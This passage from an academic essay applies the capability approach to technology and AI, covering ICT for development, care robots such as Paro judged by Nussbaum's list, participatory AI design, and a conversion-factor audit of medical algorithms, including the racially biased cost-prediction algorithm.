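Kleine designed her Choice Framework to answer that kind of question. It has four connected parts. The first is a person's resources, including money, education, health, social contacts and location. The second is the social structure around them, including laws, policies, organisations, customs and the terms on which they can use a technology. Together these determine the third part, how much choice the person has. Kleine divides this into the four aspects that Mink borrowed, from whether an option exists to whether it brings the desired result. The fourth part is the outcome. Kleine treats greater choice as the primary result of development, and results such as higher income or easier communication as secondary, with their importance depending on the person.

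An evaluator can use the framework to find out why people don't use a resource that is available to them. Suppose a shopkeeper lives near a free telecentre but doesn't use it. Not knowing that it exists would call for a leaflet, working past its closing time would call for longer opening hours, and believing that computers are for younger people would call for a patient teacher. If she has tried it and found nothing she needed, no action is called for, or at least none involving the telecentre.

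Kleine applied the framework to people with very small businesses in a rural community in Chile, a country with unusually ambitious policies for bringing its citizens online. For her book *Technologies of Choice?* she studied life in the community closely, interviewed national policy makers, and examined public internet access, computer training and Chilecompra, the government's online purchasing system. She found a wide gap between the policies' ambitions and the social and economic conditions they met. Telecentres left users free to pursue their own aims, whereas Chilecompra was built around a particular idea of how a business should compete. Kleine argued that governments should judge such policies by the choices they give people, individually and together.

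Björn-Sören Gigler, who studied indigenous communities and ICT, developed a similar framework with one extra step. He argues that access to technology has to improve a person's "informational capabilities", roughly what they can do with information, before it can improve the rest of their life. Like Kleine, he denies that more technology leads directly to more wellbeing. Frameworks of this kind are good at explaining one person's situation, but a ministry can't learn from them how many shopkeepers share it.

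### Phones and health care on a larger scale

Haenssgen and Ariana's interviews in Rajasthan and Gansu could not supply such numbers either. In *The struggle for digital inclusion* (2018), Haenssgen used survey data to examine whether phones could make some people's health care worse, rather than just fail to improve it. If doctors and clinics adapt to patients who phone, people without phones could get worse care than they had before anyone owned one.

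Haenssgen tested this hypothesis with data from a national survey of Indian households, conducted in 2005 and repeated with the same households in 2012. He used about 12,000 rural households in which someone had been ill. Mobile phones went from rare to common between those years, and, as he had predicted, their spread was associated with worse access to several forms of health care.

The study followed the same households over time, so fixed differences between them, such as distance from a town, can't easily explain the result. Another change in the same villages, such as the arrival of private clinics, still could. Even so, the study measures an effect that an evaluation of phone owners alone would miss. The effect resembles the one in Sen's example of a family without a car in a country where everyone else drives.

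### Inferring what people could have done

Haenssgen's data show who received care, and Practical Action's show how much milk the cows gave. Both are functionings, so if the goal is to assess capabilities, evaluators seem to be measuring the wrong thing.

Murphy and Gardoni (2010), in *Assessing capability instead of achieved functionings in risk analysis*, concede that their index, like the Human Development Index on which they modelled it, measures what people achieve. They consider two replies to this objection.

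The simpler reply, which Murphy and Gardoni take from the philosophers Ingrid Robeyns, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, is that for basic needs the difference between what people can do and what they actually do hardly matters. Almost everyone who can eat properly does so, and rich people who fast for a political cause are too rare to affect the statistics. Murphy and Gardoni accept this reply for the days after a disaster, when we can safely assume that people without shelter want it. The same reply applies to Haenssgen's study, since few people who are ill and could see a doctor would choose not to.

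The reply fails for less basic functionings and for the longer term. Murphy and Gardoni imagine someone with three routes to work who always takes route A. If an earthquake closes route C, this person still takes A. The functioning is unchanged, but the person has lost an option that could matter if route A were blocked.

For such cases, Murphy and Gardoni propose inferring a person's options from what similar people do. The analyst groups people by age, sex and economic position, scores each person's functionings, and computes the group's mean and standard deviation. The mean indicates how good the available options are, and the standard deviation indicates how wide their range is. Murphy and Gardoni welcome a large standard deviation as evidence of freedom, except in basic functionings, where it is a bad sign because it means that some people go without.

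The idea is ingenious, and it uses data that governments already collect. But variation within a group can have causes other than free choice. In Mbire, some women went to the animator for extra lessons and others didn't. An analyst who had grouped them by age, sex and income would conclude that they were free to choose, even though some had husbands who said no. Murphy and Gardoni suggest repeating the analysis with different groupings, but this helps only if the data include the relevant difference.

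Measuring freedom by the spread of a combined score also has a technical problem, because very different lives can have the same score. Suppose one woman scores 0.9 for study and 0.3 for leisure, and her neighbour scores 0.3 for study and 0.9 for leisure. Both average 0.6, so the standard deviation is zero and the method detects no freedom, even though the two have chosen quite differently. Comparing the full combinations would avoid this, but it would not produce a single number.

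Wolff and de-Shalit also use statistics to find out how secure a functioning is. We can judge whether someone's job will last a week or a lifetime from the record of people in similar jobs, but not from the fact that the person has a job today. This seems especially useful for technology projects. For example, a farmer in Mbire who listened to a lesson in 2010 had the capability to do so only as long as batteries kept arriving.

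A more direct method is to ask people what they could have done and why they didn't, as Kleine did. Their answers can be wrong, particularly if they have learned to expect little, and interviews are expensive. Some researchers have since written survey questions about capabilities so that they can ask more people. For a project as small as the one in Mbire, though, talking to a few of the women in the back row would have revealed more than calculating a standard deviation.

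### Effects on decisions

It is hard to find a decision that a capability assessment changed. Under Murphy and Gardoni's method, an authority should deal with intolerable risks first, then with those that are tolerable but not acceptable. It should choose the measure that achieves the most per dollar among those that would bring people above the threshold. Their papers name no authority that has done so. However, a construction research laboratory of the US Army Corps of Engineers funded the work in *Societal Risk and Resilience Analysis* (Tabandeh, Gardoni and colleagues, 2019). This funding shows that people who plan infrastructure were interested.

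Many decisions changed during the Zimbabwe project because of consultation or political pressure. Villagers got their loudspeakers, the demonstrations and the recordings of local remedies, and the president's office very likely helped to keep Bluetooth out. Practical Action never planned or evaluated the project in terms of capabilities, and Oosterlaken and her co-authors applied the approach from outside the project. Janssen's thesis, which describes the women who couldn't hear, came three years after the players arrived.

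Part of the explanation may be that funders usually want to know in advance what a project will achieve. Kleine argues that they have to accept that people's choices are never fully predictable. A proposal for a telecentre that would give residents more options, to use as they see fit, is at a disadvantage against a proposal for one that would train 200 entrepreneurs by the end of next year.

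## Judging robots and AI by Nussbaum's list, or by what communities choose

The philosophers who first applied the capability approach to AI used Nussbaum's ten central capabilities as a checklist, without the numerical indicators and weights that engineers need to assess floods and power grids by capabilities. They judged one kind of machine at a time, starting with robots that look after old or sick people.

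### Care robots and good care

Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that robots should not replace nurses in the care of older people, because only human contact can meet people's social and emotional needs. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Health Care, Capabilities, and AI Assistive Technologies*, replied that the answer depends on what good care is. The usual principles of medical ethics, such as respecting autonomy and avoiding harm, mostly rule out bad treatment without describing good treatment. He proposed using Nussbaum's list to describe it, arguing that good care respects a patient's dignity, that dignity requires the ten capabilities, and that care should therefore restore or maintain them.

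For each capability, Coeckelbergh asks what it means in the particular case, whether the care satisfies it, and whether it does so well enough to meet the threshold. Patients, carers and others involved have to answer these questions. The answers can differ from task to task, so a robot may be fit to lift a patient but not to console one. Coeckelbergh therefore rejects the Sparrows' general verdict, though he accepts that particular machines will fail at particular tasks.

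Coeckelbergh also compares robots with existing care, much of which is routine work. Nurses in large institutions have little time for personal attention, and a machine that took over the routine work could leave them more time to talk to patients. He suggests that being treated like a thing is less degrading when a machine does it than when a human being does.

This comparison shows that critics should not demand more of robots than of hospitals, but a capability theorist can still find that both fall below the threshold. Whoever sets the budget will decide whether nurses use the saved time to care for patients or lose their jobs.

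*Why care resists coding* argues that patient-facing AI cannot straightforwardly replace caregiving, because caregiving is an embodied practice that must keep responding to a patient's vulnerability over time. If so, a machine could support every capability on Nussbaum's list for a patient and still not be giving care. A capability theorist would then have to say whether care has value beyond its effect on the patient's capabilities.

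Part of that value may belong to the carer. Pearson and Borenstein (2013), who had earlier explored how robots might increase freedom for patients and carers, think a robot could help a child with impairments develop the capability to play and help the adults understand the child better. *Carebots and Caregivers* warns that looking after someone has moral value for the carer, which a robot might take away. Both effects are possible in the same hospital, since a robot could spare one nurse the lifting and leave her the better part of the job, while another nurse is replaced entirely.

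### A robot seal, item by item

Paro is a robot resembling a baby harp seal, which Takanori Shibata invented for older people, particularly those with dementia. It has soft fur, blinks, moves its tail, makes seal noises, and responds to stroking and hitting. Sharkey and Wood used Nussbaum's list in *The Paro seal robot* to weigh the robot's benefits against the objections to it. The table shows the capabilities that matter most in their discussion.

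| Capability | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation (living with others) | More conversation among residents | Less human contact if the robot replaces it |
| Affiliation (self-respect) | None identified | Humiliation |
| Emotions | Attachment, less anxiety | None identified |
| Play | Enjoyment | None identified |
| Bodily health | Possibly better health | None identified |
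| Other species | None identified | A substitute for real animals |

The evidence is strongest for conversation and company. In a randomised trial with 40 residents of a retirement home, some joined group sessions with Paro, a robot seal, while others did activities such as bus trips, bingo or crafts. Loneliness fell significantly in the Paro group compared with the other group. Residents also talked to one another more when Paro was present than when the home's dog was present or when neither was.

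However, an activities organiser led the Paro sessions, and Sharkey and Wood say it is unclear what someone would gain from being left alone with the robot. The organiser is a social conversion factor, so a home that buys the robot without paying for an organiser cannot count on the same result. Shibata or his colleagues carried out several of the other studies, which has raised doubts about the studies' objectivity.

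The effect on self-respect is much less clear, partly because it depends on what other people think. Poorly trained staff might laugh at a resident who talks to the seal, and relatives might find the sight demeaning. A neglected person with nothing else to do might play with the seal and feel humiliated. Sharkey and Wood call for more research on this.

Deception is harder still to place on the list, which has no item about seeing the world truthfully. Robert Sparrow argues that people must delude themselves about a robot pet to benefit much from it, and that designers should not encourage this. Sharkey and Wood reply that people can enjoy a pretence without believing it. Sharkey saw a man with dementia enjoy the robot seal and tell it, "whoever made you was very clever". He evidently wasn't deceived, though someone with more advanced dementia might be.

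Coeckelbergh takes the worry further by imagining a "Care Experience Machine", which gives patients the experience of all the care they need without any human involvement. He shares the intuition that connecting patients to it would be wrong, but finds it unclear why. The distinction between capability and satisfaction partly explains why, since the patients would feel that they had company without being able to be with anyone.

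Sharkey and Wood conclude that Paro's likely benefits could justify its risks. This is sensible, but it goes beyond Nussbaum's theory, under which more play can't compensate for self-respect below the threshold. *Robots and Human Dignity* considers a way around this. Nussbaum accepts that in a tragic choice, where people cannot have every capability, some may take priority. Wolff and de-Shalit call a functioning "fertile" if it tends to bring others with it, and a disadvantage "corrosive" if it damages other parts of life. Someone could argue that Paro is justified because company is fertile, provided there is no less humiliating way to supply it.

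*Robots and Human Dignity* also describes a robot that stops a person with dementia from leaving the house. The robot restricts free movement, which Nussbaum lists under bodily integrity, but it may let the person keep living at home. Her list doesn't settle which freedom matters more. It also omits privacy, a constant theme in reports on the care of older people, although an assessor could derive some protection for it from self-respect, which the list includes.

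*Robots and Human Dignity* opens with an old woman who has had no human visitors for days. A robot brings her food and talks about the weather, and she tells her robot seal, "At least you give my life some meaning". The paper suggests that Nussbaum's list may need changing because it does not distinguish real from virtual company. But Nussbaum's text on affiliation refers to showing concern for "other human beings", so an assessor who reads it carefully will notice that the woman lacks human company.

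She lacks it mainly because of decisions by her family and the care service. Pareto and Coeckelbergh (2024) object in *Social Assistive Robotics* that the ethics of care robots has focused on the relation between a robot and its user. An assessment of the seal alone would miss a decision to employ fewer carers.

### What robot researchers work on

Researchers can also use the list to review a whole field. For *Human Capabilities as Guiding Lights for the Field of AI-HRI*, Williams and Wen (2021) read the 17 research papers from a 2020 symposium on AI for human–robot interaction. They asked whether each paper identified a community it wanted to help and whether its motivation matched any of the ten capabilities, and they counted any indication they could find.

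Five papers matched at least one capability, and most of these matched several:

- Four aimed to help people avoid pain, which Nussbaum includes under senses, imagination and thought.
- Four promoted affiliation.
- Three promoted bodily health.
- Two promoted life.
- One promoted play.

Williams and Wen report no work on bodily integrity, emotions, practical reason, other species or control over one's environment. Of the remaining twelve papers, five were about making robots explainable and three about making them trustworthy, with no beneficiaries specified. Williams and Wen point out that explanation and trust aren't always good, because police or companies could use them to make people comply with surveillance.

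The sample is small and comes from one event, and Williams and Wen made the ratings themselves. They also rated the motives researchers stated, which may have little to do with whom the robots eventually help. Their other result, which needs less interpretation, is that only four of the 17 papers clearly named users other than engineers, researchers or unspecified people who happen to meet a robot. Those four concerned older adults, children undergoing medical procedures, and staff who treat stroke patients.

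Williams and Wen invented the programme of a future symposium, with one paper for each capability, to show what the field could do instead. In these imagined papers, robots hand out blankets to homeless people in parks, a robotic wheelchair crosses forest terrain, and a social robot helps sex workers report abuse by the police. Nussbaum's list clearly helped them think of neglected subjects. But homeless people might prefer a room to a blanket from a robot, and Williams and Wen warn that researchers who speculate about a community's needs without talking to it may make their work human-centred only in appearance.

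### Does justice require access to AI?

Buccella (2022), in *“AI for all” is a matter of social justice*, uses Nussbaum's list to reach a much stronger conclusion. In shortened form, her argument is this:

1. A just society secures the central capabilities for all its members.
2. To secure a capability, a society must give people access to whatever they need in order to have and use it.
3. AI has transformed some of the central capabilities and has become one of the things people need for them.
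4. So a just society gives all its members access to AI.

She uses "access" to mean both the practical opportunity to use the necessary tools and the opportunity to learn how they work. She imagines an alien who arrives in a city where bicycles are the only means of transport. The alien can function there only if it can get a bicycle and learn about bicycles, but the city must not force anyone to ride.

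Most of the difficulty lies in the third step. Buccella gives examples for seven capabilities, including disaster prediction for life, medical diagnosis for health, and social media for affiliation. She admits she has no principled criterion for deciding when AI has transformed a capability. She also assumes, without argument, that a sufficiently disruptive technology can redefine a capability.

Many of Buccella's examples support a weaker claim. If a forecast helps rescuers reach a family before a flood, the family has benefited from AI without having access to it. The family needs a good rescue service, with or without AI. The bicycle city makes access look essential because Buccella has removed every other means of transport. With a bus service, the alien could get around without a bicycle. Her argument is strongest where AI has replaced the alternatives, for instance if employers accept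 applications only through an automated system.

Even then, access is a resource, and Sen's objection to Rawls applies to it. Su-Ming Khoo, in a contribution to *Understanding Digital Inequality*, asks what "equal access" by digital means could mean when people differ so much. Lundgard (2020) argues in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* that researchers who treat fairness as a matter of allocating resources build into their systems the biases that capability theorists found in Rawls's theory. The same chatbot gives fewer opportunities to someone who can hardly read than to a lawyer. The education Buccella demands would address part of this difference, but it won't make an interface work for a blind person.

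She is more persuasive when she argues that people must be able to opt out of what AI makes possible, because capabilities leave people free to decline. In her example, a doctor recommends a treatment to a patient from an ethnic minority because an AI system found it effective, but the system may have learned from biased medical data. To accept or refuse freely, the patient needs to be able to find out whose data the system used and what risks such bias creates. Patients need not investigate this themselves if a public authority has the knowledge and tools to keep refusal possible. Buccella restates her argument in *AI and Social Justice*, on the Blog of the APA, and adds that members of affected groups should be able to appeal against decisions made with AI or veto its use.

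This right is hard to reconcile with the third step. A patient who wants treatment without the algorithm is seeking the same functioning by another route, unlike a patient who refuses all treatment and so declines that functioning. If health required AI, that other route wouldn't exist. A veto is therefore worth having only where society maintains an alternative to AI. Maintaining one is a different demand from access for everyone, and it could well be more expensive.

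### Letting communities choose

Coeckelbergh, Sharkey and Wood, and Buccella begin with capabilities that Nussbaum selected. Some researchers in "AI for social good", a field that applies AI to problems such as disease and poverty, turned to the approach because critics complained that the field's name was so vague that it covered both police reform and predictive policing. *AI for Not Bad* offered a definition of good AI based on capabilities and social justice. In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) then followed Sen in arguing that the communities an AI system will affect should choose the capabilities.

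They call their procedure PACT, short for Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies. It works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers identify the people the project will affect, often with the help of local organisations, and try to include at least one member of each group as a partner or adviser.
2. The partners agree on the length of the project, its risks and how to compensate people for their time. Community representatives have the power to end it.
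3. The partners discuss what people want to be able to do and be, what the most vulnerable need first, and which capabilities are fertile.
4. Researchers develop the system with continued participation and introduce it in stages.
5. The community judges whether the system has expanded the chosen capabilities and whether it has damaged others.

Bondi and colleagues make their guiding questions open-ended because they fear that a checklist would let projects win approval too easily.

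They also distrust simple voting, because a majority might want a polluting factory beside a river even though it would severely harm the people living there. They prefer moderated discussion that seeks decisions everyone can reasonably accept, and cite vTaiwan, a programme that uses an online platform to find common ground on legislation. Sometimes there is no common ground. If a community accepts elephant hunting and the researchers want to prevent poaching, the researchers may have to abandon the project, preferably before investing much in it.

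Bondi and colleagues do not report a project that went through the whole procedure. Their fullest example from their own work is a pair of workshops in Mumbai called "AI vs. tuberculosis", which brought together health officials, non-profit organisations, companies, researchers and other specialists. The participants quickly identified urgent needs, many of which AI researchers alone would not have considered, and people who rarely communicated with each other started to discuss solutions.

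The workshops are good evidence for consulting people outside computer science, but they hardly test PACT. The account doesn't mention patients among the participants, and it describes no finished system or change in anyone's capabilities. The workshops' name also suggests that the organisers had chosen AI in advance, although Bondi and colleagues hold that communities should decide whether to use it at all.

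A proper test would require a field trial. Bondi and colleagues note that such a trial may take months or years and earn researchers little extra credit from reviewers, while they can prepare a conventional experiment in as little as a week. Bondi and colleagues don't endorse any particular way of measuring capabilities for the final step.

### The case for a list and the case for deliberation

Bondi and colleagues think context matters too much for any single set of rules to determine whether a project does good. Defenders of Nussbaum's list can reply that it is general on purpose. Coeckelbergh's questions, for example, leave it to patients and carers to work out what affiliation or play requires in a particular home. The list's breadth is also useful because it prompts people to discuss subjects they hadn't planned to. Participants in a workshop on tuberculosis are unlikely to bring up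 play on their own, and Mink discovered that the silk reelers she studied missed working together only when she looked at the rest of their lives.

Recent design work draws on both methods. Kimhur and Janssen's 2025 guide starts from what the target group values, which is closer to Sen, but it also includes Brummel's cards, which are based on Nussbaum's list. This combination seems good, since the cards remind people of what they might overlook and people still do the ranking themselves. But it doesn't solve the problem that someone may rank self-respect last and then lose it.

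Another objection is that the list may impose one culture's values on everyone else. Williams and Wen, who use the list themselves, ask who decides what belongs on it and how different cultures might rank its items. Nussbaum replies that the list is a proposal and that nobody has to use the capabilities on it. This reply works better for an individual who dislikes play than for a community that would have written a different list. In the elephant example, researchers who followed Nussbaum could appeal to the capability to live with concern for animals. Bondi and colleagues would respect the community's choice, but that means siding with the hunters against any villagers who want the hunting to stop.

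Researchers also have influence when they consult people, because they decide whom to invite, which problem to discuss and when the group has agreed.

Adaptive preferences are a particular problem for deliberation. Bondi and colleagues criticise utilitarians for relying on preferences that people might not have in better circumstances, but a panel's members can have such preferences too. If a researcher asked the old woman what she wanted from technology, she might request a better seal and not mention visitors, because she had stopped expecting any. Discussion could help if she met others in her position who expected more, but she would also need to be able to speak up and have them take her seriously.

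*Keeping an AI on the mental health of vulnerable populations* applies Jacobs's capability sensitive design to conversational AI in mental health and treats "epistemic participation", roughly the opportunity to contribute what one knows, as a capability. Designers would then have to ask whether a system makes it harder for patients to have a say about their own condition. A defender of Nussbaum's list could similarly ask the organisers of a panel whether its format makes it harder for participants to have a say, using her approach to help check whether the deliberation was fair.

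Bondi and colleagues already rely on something like a list when they insist that nobody should lose basic entitlements for the sake of overall welfare. If the people beside the river reluctantly accepted the factory after a long discussion, Bondi and colleagues would have to specify which entitlements it violated in order to object. They would probably start with health and shelter, which are both on Nussbaum's list.

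Both sides also have to deal with technology that changes what people understand by a capability, as social networking sites may have done with friendship. Coeckelbergh (2012), in *How I learned to love the robot*, argues that the capability approach therefore needs interpretation and "techno-moral imagination", which he illustrates with a scenario about elderly care. *Robots and Human Dignity* recounts a scenario of his in which "Grandpa" meets people through social networks while physically alone in a sealed pod. Most people today would call him isolated, but people who grow up with such pods might not.

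Defenders of Nussbaum's list can keep affiliation on it and reinterpret what it means, while supporters of deliberation can consult people again as their views change. But neither method shows whether people now understand friendship better or have adapted to having no visitors. Someone who has both robotic care and regular visits can at least compare them, which is a reason to study care robots while human carers still come.

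## Auditing AI through conversion factors

Nussbaum's list and community deliberation can help people decide what an AI system should do for them, but they don't help a data scientist decide what to do about a patient whose blood tests are missing. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) proposes an internal audit for such decisions, in which auditors look for conversion factors in the way developers handle data and build models. The proposal covers only medical AI and what a company should do beyond obeying the law.

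### Two questions for an auditor

Ratti and Graves criticize both of the existing ways companies can audit AI for ethics. One is to check a system against a list of principles, such as respect for autonomy or explainability. But a company and an outside auditor may understand the same principle differently, and even if they agree, it is unclear what in an algorithm would show that it embodies respect for autonomy.

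Auditors can also measure how a system treats legally protected groups. This gives them a definite result to report, but there are many measures of fairness, and some are incompatible. A developer who uses the software's default measure has made a moral choice without thinking about it.

Ratti and Graves would have auditors ask how a system affects people's central capabilities. They admit that this sounds no more definite than asking whether it respects autonomy. Conversion factors are supposed to make it definite, because a system expands a capability only for people who have the right ones. Auditors therefore ask two questions:

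1. Which conversion factors must people have to benefit from the system?
2. How does the system's design handle information and assumptions about those factors?

The first question calls for philosophical and sociological research, and the second for a technical investigation.

Ratti has since softened the complaint about principles. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025), he argues that critics who call principles too vague to apply are treating them as rules. He compares principles to a constitution, from which a community still has to work out specific standards. That seems fair, but capabilities require the same work, since someone has to get from "bodily health" to a decision about missing blood tests. The case for the audit depends on how much conversion factors help with that work.

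### The algorithm that predicted spending

Ratti and Graves illustrate the first question with an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this type to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the algorithm's use at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

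The researchers compared the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above that cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

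The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost without using race, and was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate predictions of spending understated how much care Black patients needed.

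This supports the complaint about fairness measures. An auditor would have found almost no bias when comparing the scores with later costs, but a great deal when comparing them with illness.

Ratti and Graves explain the algorithm's bias through conversion factors. Spending is a reasonable sign of need only among people who can get care, which depends on conversion factors such as a full-time job, health insurance, a stable income and a clinic nearby. The developers assumed that everyone had these, so the algorithm overlooked people who didn't.

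Their explanation is broadly right, but a lack of insurance cannot explain the gap in this study, because everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other obstacles, including transport, child care, work demands and not knowing when to seek care. They also consider discrimination and distrust, and cite a randomised trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care from Black doctors. These are also conversion factors, but they need different remedies, so an auditor who attributed the gap only to "access to health care" might recommend insurance for people who already had it.

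The first audit question also does not fit this case exactly. Ratti and Graves ask what "end users" need in order to benefit, but the hospital, not the patients, used this algorithm. A lack of transport could harm a patient in two ways. It could keep past spending low, which would lower the score, and it could make the extra appointments hard to attend if the patient did get a place. Correcting the scores would solve only the first problem.

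Correcting them was fairly simple. The researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total costs, 21.0 per cent when it predicted avoidable costs, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic conditions.

### A diabetes programme, stage by stage

For the second question, Ratti and Graves imagine a company that delivers meals to people with diabetes. An AI system searches health records for the patients who would benefit most.

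The developers first have to define the problem. They will probably aim at better health outcomes, such as lower blood sugar, but Ratti and Graves want them to consider "health agency" as well, the health scholar Jennifer Prah Ruger's term for people's ability to pursue the health goals they value. Delivering a nutritious meal achieves little if the patient doesn't want to eat it. The developers might therefore look in the records for signs of motivation, and for obstacles such as having no transport to a shop with nutritious food. They should not assume that every patient has a freezer and a microwave, because homeless patients may have neither.

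Ratti and Graves don't discuss what the company should do about a patient without a freezer. It could deliver hot meals or drop the patient as unlikely to benefit. Both options account for the conversion factor, and dropping the patient is cheaper. Selecting for motivation carries a similar risk, since people who have learned to expect little from doctors may look unmotivated. The auditors would need a further rule that a missing conversion factor is first of all a reason to change the programme. Nussbaum's threshold supports this rule, because she holds that people who need more help to reach it should get more.

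When the developers acquire data, they will be tempted to use records that export cleanly and leave out scanned documents, which have many gaps and errors after conversion to text. The builders of MEDomics, a real system for organising medical data, chose people whose records were extensive, continuous and complete. But scans may come disproportionately from underserved areas, so leaving them out could exclude the people who live there.

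Missing data raise a similar problem. A patient with no recent blood sugar results may be unable to get to the clinic, may be ignoring medical advice, or may be testing carefully at home without reporting the results. If developers fill every gap with an average, they treat all three cases alike.

During modelling, developers often reduce many variables to a few. Access to health care depends on many separate factors, and unless developers model it explicitly, they may discard it as noise.

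The team could validate the system by surveying the patients who received meals. It would also have to compare the programme with cheaper options, such as giving out nutritional information, and consider the consequences of wrongly leaving patients out. Ratti and Graves suggest that a threshold could make the problem more manageable, for example by requiring that everyone have access to one nutritious meal a day.

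They follow only one capability, health, through these stages to keep the example simple, although they accept Nussbaum's view that the ten capabilities cannot be traded against one another. Auditors who looked only at health would miss that a patient who receives single portions may stop eating with the family.

### The four-step audit

Ratti and Graves turn this analysis into a procedure:

1. Once a preliminary version of the system exists, the developers write a detailed account of how they built it, including any standard documents that describe the data and the model.
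2. Software flags passages in the documentation that concern conversion factors. The internal auditor chooses the search terms with other experts.
3. Internal auditors, who should be ethicists or social scientists, combine the flagged passages with research into what people need in order to benefit. They can also use ordinary fairness measures to see whether the system excludes particular groups.
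4. The auditors discuss the results with the developers, perhaps in a workshop, and look for ways to change the design.

In the diabetes example, workshop participants might discuss how the company measures success. If the company relies on blood sugar tests that patients do themselves, it may be assuming knowledge that few of them have.

The second step is the weakest. The software can find a paragraph about transport, but the most damaging assumptions may be ones the developers never thought to write down, and a search for "freezer" finds nothing if nobody considered freezers. An auditor who thought to search for costs could have caught the spending algorithm more easily, because its documentation would presumably have stated that it predicted them. Ratti and Graves also hope to use numbers from the software to compare projects over time. But counting flagged passages would mostly measure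 how much developers write about conversion factors, and a team could improve its count without changing the system.

A finished version of the software may not exist. In *Mark Graves on Auditing Medical AI*, Graves describes a tool he was developing to search documents for ethical concepts and highlight them, but the 2025 article describes such a tool only as a possibility and reports no results. Nobody appears to have published an audit that follows the four steps, or a direct reply to the proposal.

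### Would a bias audit find the same problems?

A careful bias audit would have been enough to find the flaw in the spending algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues found it without the capability approach, by comparing the scores with patients' health, and other researchers have since built that lesson into their methods. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. It also includes a warning about a stroke model that relied on colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury, which reflect how often someone uses health care rather than their risk of stroke. An auditor looking for conversion factors would aim to find this kind of error.

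Statistical tools can also help. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method called AEquity on the choice between predicting costs and predicting illness. It reports that AEquity could identify the less biased target even with a small sample of 1,024 patients.

A capability audit adds more after the algorithm has selected patients, because it checks whether they can use what they are offered. Suppose that 30 per cent of the diabetes patients in every racial group have no freezer. Comparing the groups would reveal no disparity, but these patients still couldn't store the frozen meals.

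Lundgard gives a similar example from hiring. A job platform could correct for past discrimination by sending more application tests to candidates from disadvantaged groups. If the tests don't work with screen readers, blind candidates receive them but still have no fair chance at the job. An auditor who checked only the number of tests sent, which is easy to check, could conclude that the platform had succeeded.

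An advantage of the capability approach is that the same auditors have to consider both whom the system selects and what those people can do afterwards. Companies might otherwise give these questions to separate teams or not assign them to anyone. The approach is not strictly necessary for finding either problem, since an accessibility expert would notice the one with screen readers and a good pilot study would reveal the missing freezers.

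### Who would act on the findings?

Ratti and Graves want the final workshop to change the design, but they don't specify who makes the final decision if the developers disagree, or whether the auditors can delay a release. They call the workshop the most participatory part of the audit, yet the participants they describe are auditors and developers, not patients. Community representatives, by contrast, can end a project under Bondi and colleagues' procedure.

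Wu (2024) criticises most ethics-based audits for assuming preset principles and starting only after development. The same criticism partly applies to Ratti and Graves' audit, which uses Nussbaum's list and begins with a preliminary system. This timing limits the auditors too, because the company has already decided to deliver meals rather than, for example, pay for groceries.

Ratti argues that ethicists inside companies need to understand corporate management because they have to persuade colleagues to accept constraints that may reduce profits. He mentions Google's firing of ethicists such as Timnit Gebru. He also separates work that aims to build better systems from work that studies how systems and their surroundings affect each other. He puts the capability audit in the second group and says that such work can succeed as analysis alone, which is a modest standard for an audit meant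 to change a product.

The company that made the spending algorithm responded to criticism. Obermeyer and colleagues, who had no previous contact with the company, shared their results, and the company repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the algorithm to predict a combination of health and costs reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The researchers and the company then began an unpaid collaboration to improve the algorithm.

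The researchers acknowledge that one cooperative company proves little, but it probably helped that the company could check the result on its own data and that the remedy left most of its system unchanged. Auditors of the meal programme could similarly report how many patients received food they couldn't store, but persuading the company to pay for hot meals would be harder.

### Models that anyone can use

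The meal company can find out who its patients are and what they lack, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't list the conversion factors of everyone who might use it. The same user may also want help with a contract at one time and a rash at another.

Auditors could instead study one use closely. Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, did this for questions about sexual and reproductive health. They selected eight of Nussbaum's capabilities as relevant and watched 12 people look up answers using an older ChatGPT model, Google Search and a chatbot that gives fixed replies to keywords. Each person researched one assigned question with all three tools.

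The same feature could help one person and hinder another. Three participants researched whether birth control causes depression. ChatGPT's confident tone convinced one of them that he didn't need to ask for sources, while another was sceptical, asked for statistics and received links to studies. The simple chatbot's advice to talk to a doctor reassured one participant, but another pointed out that it would be useless in the middle of sex. An average satisfaction score would have hidden these differences.

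This study seems to be the closest anyone has come to a capability audit of such a model, although it was an outside study and did not follow the four steps. Zhong and colleagues describe the tools as expanding or constraining participants' capabilities, which is more than they could observe. Participants spent at most ten minutes with each tool on a question they hadn't chosen, so the study mainly shows how they reacted to the answers.

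An audit could also test whether the model can work out a user's conversion factors. For *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 messages in which people ask for help without stating what restricts them, basing the situations on reports by United Nations agencies and human rights organisations. In one message, a girl in Afghanistan, where girls over twelve cannot attend secondary school, watches her twin brother leave for class each morning. People familiar with the regions concerned correctly recognised the situation in 94.5 per cent of a random sample of 200 messages.

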